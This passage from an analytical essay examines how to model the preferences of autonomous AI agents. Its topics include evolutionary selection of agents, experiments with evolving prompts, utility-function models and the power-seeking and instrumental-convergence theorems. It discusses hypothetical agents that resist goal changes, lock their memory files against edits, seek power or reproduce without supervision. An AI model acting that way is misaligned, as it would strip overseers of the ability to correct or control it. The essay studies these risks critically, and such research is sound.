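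Training on long tasks therefore selects for persistence, a much weaker property than having a utility function. Suppose the example agent sets out to fund 100 operations, gets around every obstacle and then stops. It wanted something in Soares's sense, but it may have no settled view of how many operations a research project is worth, and it might still make Allais's choices when offered gambles. A developer who scores it only on finishing the task has no reason to correct either problem.

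Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate part that holds the goal. He expects their behaviour to depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts over time. He thinks a full superintelligence would have settled on a particular goal, at least in its behaviour. If so, a utility function fitted to an earlier system might describe only one stage in the process of settling on a goal, and nobody could safely use it to predict the system's later goals.

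### What natural selection would need

The forecast in *the word agent is ambiguous* depends on competition rather than training. It suggests that, under certain models of the world, there will be millions of freebooters on the open internet, multiplying until they run short of resources. Selection would then favour parasitism and power-seeking, which would come to dominate wherever the agents operate.

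This kind of selection requires agents that make copies with some variation, pass on the traits that vary, and survive or multiply at different rates because of them. Today's agents only partly meet these conditions.

| Requirement | What present agents have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying with variation | Text files that take seconds to copy and that a model can rewrite | People, not other agents, set up most new agents |
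| Heritable goals | A SOUL.md that a copy can inherit | The model's own tendencies come from a company, not from a parent agent |
| Differences in survival | Computing bills that an agent must pay to keep running | An owner's credit card may pay them whatever the agent does |

An agent therefore inherits two separate things, its model and its memory files. If a thousand agents run on the same model, competition among them can favour some memory files over others but can't change the model. When the company replaces the model, all thousand may change at once, including those that were doing best.

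The models themselves also face selection, since companies copy and develop some and retire others. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their descendants as the units that evolve. But people do this selecting, and they mostly want models that are useful to them. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, compare this to the domestication of animals. They agree that very intelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

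Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that this will happen. They draw much the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans define success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that their examples of evolving prompts and models are still domestication, because humans set the benchmarks and control the copying. A freebooter could fall into both categories if its model is domesticated but nobody supervises its memory files.

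Those files could change much faster than genes. If the example agent learns that a supplier cheats, it can write this down, and any copy it makes will inherit the note. Describing the work by Müller and colleagues, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could inherit such acquired traits instead of waiting for useful mutations.

### Experiments with evolving language models

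Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested whether a language model can evolve. Exact copies of a model's weights have no variation, so Hintze had tiny models reproduce through a "genome", a short program that trains a new model to output the same program. Errors in that output were the mutations. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies and the rest didn't work, because almost any change broke the code. When Hintze added comments that the program ignored, all 20 of a mutant's offspring inherited its mutated comment.

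Selection improved the replicators, but the parts it didn't act on drifted. If this also holds for memory files, the example agent's liking for hospitals would tend to fade from its descendants unless it helped them survive. Selection can also end evolution, because it generally favours accurate copying and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. This happened in some of Hintze's populations.

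Hintze thinks competing lineages of large language models are still far off, largely because training a capable offspring is expensive. This cost is less of an obstacle for freebooters, because they can share a rented model and copy only their files.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let system prompts evolve. They gave 20 agents the same multiplication and subtraction problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers were free, but every token the agent wrote cost 1. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors. In a third group, they removed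 agents at random.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 383 |

The agents' arithmetic collapsed when they were charged for tokens. Wrong answers weren't penalised, but agents that wrote less did less working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. Accuracy rose when agents were removed at random. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone didn't cause the collapse. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

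None of these agents was trying to survive or to save money. Pilgrim and colleagues never told them about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, and gave them no feedback or memory. Selection produced a policy that saved money, and the successful prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

The difference would show if the market changed. An agent that wanted to stay solvent would start checking its work once it learned that wrong answers carried a fine of 500. A silent calculator with 10% accuracy would carry on as before and lose an average of 350 units a round, so it would typically be bankrupt after three rounds. An observer who had fitted a utility function for money to the calculator's earlier behaviour would have wrongly predicted that it would start checking its work.

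The experiment is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, since the researchers did all the copying and wrote the market rules. It also used only one task and one model, and the outcome of selection may depend heavily on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about donating to others and the better-performing half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those running on GPT-4o. Competition can therefore have results other than parasitism.

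Agents can also act as though they want to survive even when they haven't been selected for it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world gathered energy and reproduced without being told to survive. Most reproduced soon after reaching the required minimum of 150 units of energy, while others built up larger reserves first. The models had probably learned such behaviour from text about living things.

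### Competition between agents that can change their goals

An agent that can rewrite its own goals can change them without selection. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that a very capable AI might change its utility function so that others treat it better. Suppose the example agent wants a laboratory to start work now and promises to pay later. The laboratory may refuse, because once the work is done, the agent would gain by keeping the money. If the agent could visibly change itself so that it hated breaking promises, the laboratory would agree, and the agent would get more research, a better result even as judged by its old utility function.

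Miller and colleagues then consider what happens under extreme competition, which they define by four conditions:

1. Many AI systems compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. Any system that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
3. All of them have the same technology.
4. They don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

Suppose an agent devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others and the remaining 1 − p to its original goals. Other agents prefer allies that care more about staying loyal to them, so an agent with p = 0.51 gets slightly more resources than one with p = 0.50. If that difference decides which of them survives, agents with p = 0.51 then lose to agents with p = 0.52 in the same way, and so on until p is close to 1. The agents would then have nearly the same utility function, whatever their original goals were.

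Miller and colleagues give exceptions. The agents might agree to limit p, although each would be tempted to cheat. There might also be no single best utility function. Suppose an aggressive agent gets 10 units when it meets a passive one, which gets nothing. Two passive agents get 5 each, and two aggressive ones lose 5 each. If a share x of the population is aggressive, an aggressive agent averages 10 − 15x and a passive one 5 − 5x. The averages are equal at x = 0.5, so the population settles at half of each. An observer who knew everything about the competition still couldn't tell which kind of agent they had met.

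Today's freebooters are far from meeting these conditions. They nearly share the same technology, because many rent the same few models, but an agent funded by a forgotten credit card can keep running even if it is much less competitive than the others. The agents would also need to see each other's utility functions. The example agent could show the laboratory a SOUL.md containing the instruction "always pay your debts", but the laboratory couldn't be sure that the model would follow it or that the agent wouldn't edit the file the next day.

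More importantly, Miller and colleagues assume that each agent is rational and has a utility function. Their argument is about which utility function competition would favour, so it can't show that competition turns other kinds of agent into maximisers. Levine suggests that competition may do this, because agents with cyclic preferences lose money to those that exploit them. But that pressure acts only on weaknesses that rivals find and use, so it wouldn't affect an agent whose preferences have harmless gaps.

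## Choosing a model and what it allows you to predict

Training and competition may produce persistent agents whose preferences still have gaps or inconsistencies, so an observer can't choose a model on theoretical grounds alone. The candidates include a single utility function and models that allow for random errors, options the agent can't compare, subagents that disagree, or a role with its own norms. Several of these may fit the same record of choices but predict different future ones.

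### One utility function, with or without noise

A single utility function gives the most definite predictions. The example agent has u(H) = 1 for a hospital donation, u(R) = 0.6 for research and u(C) = 0 for computing, so it should always choose research over a gamble with equal chances of a donation and computing. The best evidence for this model would be the agent almost always picking the option with the higher expected utility in new gambles. The accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman found on held-out choices is weaker evidence, because those choices didn't involve gambles.

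Few agents are reliable enough for an observer to ignore their errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common way to allow for them, Boltzmann rationality. As in the calculation for the mouse and the cheese, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), and a higher β means fewer errors. With β = 5, the example agent should choose research over the even gamble only 62% of the time, because their expected utilities differ by just 0.1. It should choose a 90% chance of a donation over research 82% of the time. This model suits agents whose errors mostly involve options of nearly equal value. The example agent would still need two scales, because its earlier choice rates between guaranteed outcomes didn't fit the utilities measured with gambles.

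Noise can't represent a mistake that the agent makes every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many such mistakes as ways of saving effort. If the example agent repeats last month's payment when it is short of computing time, they would give more weight to the choices it makes after longer thought. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that always picks what it likes most behaves exactly like one with the opposite preferences that always picks what it likes least.

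Independent noise around one ranking also cannot explain the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found. They had seven open models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in driving dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Models' choices remained significantly intransitive when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

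Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw one of several rankings each time it answers. Suppose the example agent is equally likely to use the rankings H-R-C, R-C-H and C-H-R. It will pick H over R, R over C, and C over H two times in three each, which is a cycle, even though each ranking is transitive. If it instead keeps one ranking for a whole session, it will never make all three of those choices in the same session, whereas independent noise in each choice would sometimes produce all three.

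Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the driving dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for jokes. One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. OLMo 3 7B seemed to need nearly five to compare city populations, although the fitting method becomes less reliable at five. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings are probably different patterns of error. Finding several rankings in an agent's choices therefore doesn't show that each represents a different set of values.

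### Preferences with gaps

An observer can model incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. One option counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Suppose every function assigns 1 to a donation and 0 to computing, but the value assigned to research ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The model then predicts that the example agent will refuse to swap research for a 30% chance of a donation but will accept a 90% chance. If the chance is between 40% and 80%, the model makes no prediction.

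As with the car and the $3,000, the evidence for a gap in an agent's preferences is that it still has no preference between two options after one is clearly improved. A noisy agent may also turn down the improved option, so the observer should offer the choice between research and a chance of a donation many times, at different odds. A noisy agent with β = 5 should choose the chance of a donation 27% of the time when that chance is 40%, rising smoothly to 73% of the time when it is 80%. An agent with a gap could choose it equally often across that range, or pick the same option every time.

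Asking the agent whether it can compare two options probably won't work. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a list of preferences that left some comparisons open. On one task, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered all the matched questions that had a definite answer. These weren't the models' own preferences, but a model that overlooks a gap in a written list may also overlook one in its own preferences.

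The gap may also persist, because an agent that looks ahead and remembers which options it has turned down can keep the gap without being exploitable.

### Committees and markets of subagents

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* proposes that when an agent can't compare two options, it keeps whichever one it already has. Wentworth shows that a committee in which every member has a veto can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite number of outcomes. The minimum number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences.

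The example agent might have two subagents, one that cares about the hospital and one that cares about research. The research subagent vetoes swapping a research voucher for a donation voucher, and the hospital subagent vetoes the reverse swap. An observer can test this by offering the swap from both starting points. An agent with an ordinary preference would swap in one direction, while this one would refuse both times.

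The veto matters more to the model's predictions than the subagents do. A committee that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, and an observer who can choose any voting rule could probably describe almost any behaviour as a committee's. So modelling an agent as a group of subagents predicts very little unless you also specify how they reach decisions.

Wentworth's main example of such a system is a financial market. Traders struggle to exploit it, yet it generally has no utility function over its total holdings, because what it buys depends on who inside it has the money. For example, if the hospital subagent spends two thirds of its money on donations and the rest on research, and the research subagent does the opposite, their combined spending on each depends on how much money each subagent has.

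| Hospital subagent's money | Research subagent's money | Total donated | Total spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $80 | $20 | $60 | $40 |

The agent has $100 and faces the same prices in both cases. A utility function fitted to its total spending in the first case would not predict its spending in the second. If spending changes while prices and the total budget stay the same, an observer should check whether the scaffold keeps separate budgets.

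Soares later persuaded Wentworth that capable subagents would not stay in this position, and *Why Not Subagents?* explains how they could escape it. Suppose the agent can hold a small joint grant, a large joint grant or a grant for research alone. Both subagents prefer the large joint grant to the small one, but the research grant is the hospital subagent's last choice and the research subagent's first. The hospital subagent will veto a swap from the small joint grant to the research grant, and the research subagent will veto a swap from the research grant to the large joint one.

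If each subagent drops its veto, the agent can move from the small joint grant to the research grant and then to the large joint grant. One of these swaps may come up more often than the other, so the subagents drop each veto at random, with probabilities set so that the agent ends up with the research grant exactly as often as before. On average, the only change is that the agent gets the large joint grant more often and the small one less often, which both subagents prefer. If they drop both vetoes, the agent ranks all three grants and acts as though it has a single utility function.

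*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that the contract may fail if the subagents disagree about which offers are likely. It also notes that, oddly, the subagents think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. In a comment on the post, Thornley objects that the argument considers only one decision rule, under which a subagent blocks any trade that is worse for it at that moment. An agent that plans ahead could accept both swaps without filling the gap in its preferences.

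Whether subagents can make a contract depends on what they are. If a scaffold runs two models that manage separate budgets and can message each other, they could agree on a contract and write it into a shared file, but competing tendencies in a single model have no obvious way to do that. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a language model as a combination of several probability distributions, each of which can count as an agent with its own utilities. The paper's mathematics can be used to describe subagents inside a model, but it isn't evidence that their vetoes or bargains explain any particular choice.

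### A role with norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences explain very little, because we can know which option someone prefers without knowing why. In their account, a person judges the options by separate standards, such as honesty or health, weighs those standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decides. The weights can differ between situations, as they do for someone who is both a parent and an employee, and some options may remain unranked.

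An observer could model the example agent as playing the role of a careful charity trustee, with norms such as "don't lie to donors". Suppose someone offers the hospital $10,000 if the agent misleads another donor. A utility function over donations, research and computing predicts that the agent will accept, because lying isn't one of the outcomes it covers. The trustee model predicts that the agent will refuse, even if the offer rises to $100,000. Refusals that don't depend on the size of the offer are good evidence for the trustee model. So are many preferences changing at once when SOUL.md is edited to describe a different role.

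The observer could account for the refusal by adding "has lied" to the list of outcomes and giving it a very low utility. But the observer would have to think about the agent's role to know that lying belonged on the list.

Training gives some reason to expect role-like behaviour. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, harmless or truthful, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that training on those ratings teaches the model the standards of a role. However, they propose roles as a guide to designing AI systems, mostly ones that serve people, not as a way to predict AI agents that work for themselves. If the model is only playing the role of a trustee, as the role-play view suggests, an unusual prompt might make it stop acting like one.

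A role is also vague about quantities. "Be a good trustee" doesn't specify how many hours of research are worth one patient's treatment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people can usually weigh their values against each other within a narrow setting, so a utility function may work well there. An observer could use the example agent's role to predict which payments it will consider, and a utility function to predict which of those it will choose.

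### Why a maximiser might want power

If a single utility function passes every test, many writers on AI safety would use it to infer much more than the agent's next payment. Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents whose final goals differ widely will want many of the same things as means to those goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal is to donate to a hospital can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. If somebody rewrites its goal to favour research, the hospital will get less, so it has a reason to prevent such changes. It also has a reason to want more money and computing power, which help with almost any project.

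Whether these reasons apply depends on details that are missing from a list of H, R and C. Suppose the example agent has $100. If it donates the money now, it can't pay for computing and stops running. If it buys computing instead, it has an 80% chance of earning $150 to donate next month. The table gives the expected utility of each choice, in dollars, under two utility functions.

| What the agent values | Donate now | Buy computing |
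|---|---|---|
| The total the hospital ever receives | 100 | 0.8 × 150 = 120 |
| What the hospital receives this month | 100 | 0 |

An agent with the utility function in the top row should buy computing and stop anyone from changing its goal before next month. An agent with the utility function in the bottom row should donate, and has no reason to care what happens to its SOUL.md afterwards. A long time horizon isn't enough to make buying computing worthwhile. If the agent wanted the hospital to receive at least $100 at some point, it should donate now, because donating is certain to succeed and buying computing has only an 80% chance.

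In both cases the agent may rank computing last as an outcome. Abels and colleagues distinguish the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which also depends on what the agent expects to happen and what it expects to do next. To test whether the agent values computing for its own sake or only as a means, the observer could offer it computing time that expires before the agent can make another payment. An agent that wants computing only as a means should no longer pay for it.

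### What follows if the goals are unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much an observer can predict without knowing an agent's goals. He imagines an expected-utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function. The random process must treat all outcomes alike and be able to produce any utilities, and it almost never makes all outcomes equally good. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways and proves how often the random agent will choose more power over less.

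| The more powerful position | How often the random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Offers every lottery the other does, and more | More than half the time |
| Extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Would offer all the other's lotteries and more if the outcomes swapped labels | At least half the time |
| Would extend beyond them in every direction if the outcomes swapped labels | More than half the time |

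Suppose such an agent can choose between an account that pays only for research or computing and one that also pays for donations. If there are no ties between outcomes, a donation is its favourite with probability 1/3, and it then takes the broader account. Otherwise the accounts are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it takes the broader account two times in three. That is a real tendency, but anyone who knew the agent's favourite outcome could make a much better prediction.

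Many positions can't be ranked against each other under any of these definitions. Suppose one account lets the agent rule out one of three outcomes of its choice, leaving an even chance of each of the others. A second account lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that assigns utility 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third gets an expected utility of 1 from the first account and 0.8 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two gets 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the random agent's choices in all such cases.

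The results give some support to the claim that agents will try to survive. If an agent could get the same outcomes by staying on and doing nothing as by shutting down, staying on can only add options. That assumption doesn't hold for the example agent, because staying on costs money that the hospital could have had. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation in agents with random desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he did find biases towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later.

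Tarsney expects the results to matter most for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would be tempted to seek such power, unless trying would lose them a lot or their other prospects were already excellent. The results are much less informative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. They also depend on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney doubts that exploitation would force agents to do so. An observer therefore can't simply apply them to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

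### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often infer a much stronger claim about power from a weak one. Money would plausibly help many agents achieve their goals, but it is harder to show that they will pursue it, and harder still to show that they will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. Similarly, the example agent might value computing enough to buy it but not enough to steal it.

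Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known power-seeking theorems in 2021. They showed that, for most ways of shuffling a fixed set of rewards among the states an agent could end up in, the agent does at least as well by keeping more states within reach. For example, if an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of nine other states, and all ten rewards differ, shutting down is best in only one shuffle in ten.

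Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing power. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

The second problem is that the result depends on how you count the states. If someone replaces the shutdown state with 90 connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave, then a harmless state is best in ten shuffles out of 11. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, people could make most agents safe by offering them this "Dreamland". But a sensible agent might treat all 90 states as much the same, in which case the number of states isn't a good guide to what it would do.

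Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent's likely values by shuffling its rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Similarly, training makes some utility functions far more likely than others.

This last objection seems right, but training could also make power-seeking more likely than it would be by chance. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about language models, partly because GPT-4o refused to give people tumours for research when told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. That refusal is a stated preference from an older model with nothing at stake, so it is weak evidence about what an agent with money and tools would do.

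### Utility functions with safe properties

A maximiser can have a utility function that gives it no reason to seek power. Suppose the example agent's utility is 0 for any history in which it breaks the law or blocks a change to SOUL.md. For every other history, its utility is 1 plus the amount the hospital receives this year in thousands of dollars, up to a limit of 6. Its preferences can satisfy all four axioms, so money pumps won't work on it. Yet it has no reason to resist a new goal, or to earn more once it reaches the limit. It could still be very good at raising money, just as a chess program can beat any human while searching only legal moves.

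Some utility functions that look limited can still be unsafe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an agent that gets a different reward function in each context and adds up its rewards over time. If it got a reward of 10 a month while raising money and 2 while checking accounts, it would have a reason to stop people from asking it to check accounts. They suggest giving the agent complete preferences within any fixed schedule of contexts and no preferences between schedules. It would then have no reliable tendency to change the schedule, but they don't know how to train such preferences on a large scale.

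Even if a safe utility function exists, training may not produce it. Developers can score an agent's profits much more easily than they can check whether each of its actions was acceptable. A rule may also have loopholes. For example, an agent might obey "don't block a change to SOUL.md" but talk somebody out of making the change. Tarsney suggests that, to an observer who knows nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

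Testing for power-seeking is therefore better than inferring it from the existence of a utility function. In a simulation with imaginary money, the observer could offer the example agent a cheap way to lock SOUL.md against outside changes. If the agent wants to maximise the hospital's total donations and expects somebody to rewrite its goal, it should pay. If it follows the safer utility function above, it should refuse, even if the lock is free.

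### Matching the model to the test results

Describing an agent may require more than one of these models, such as a role that limits its options and a noisy utility function for how it chooses among them.

| What the tests show | Model to try first |
|---|---|
| In new gambles, it almost always picks the higher expected utility | A single utility function |
| Most of its errors involve options of nearly equal value | A utility function with noise |
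| Its cycles persist when wording and order stay fixed | Several rankings |
| It still has no preference after a clear improvement to one option | A set of utility functions that must agree |
| It keeps whichever option it already has | A committee with vetoes |
| It refuses some actions at any price | A role with norms |
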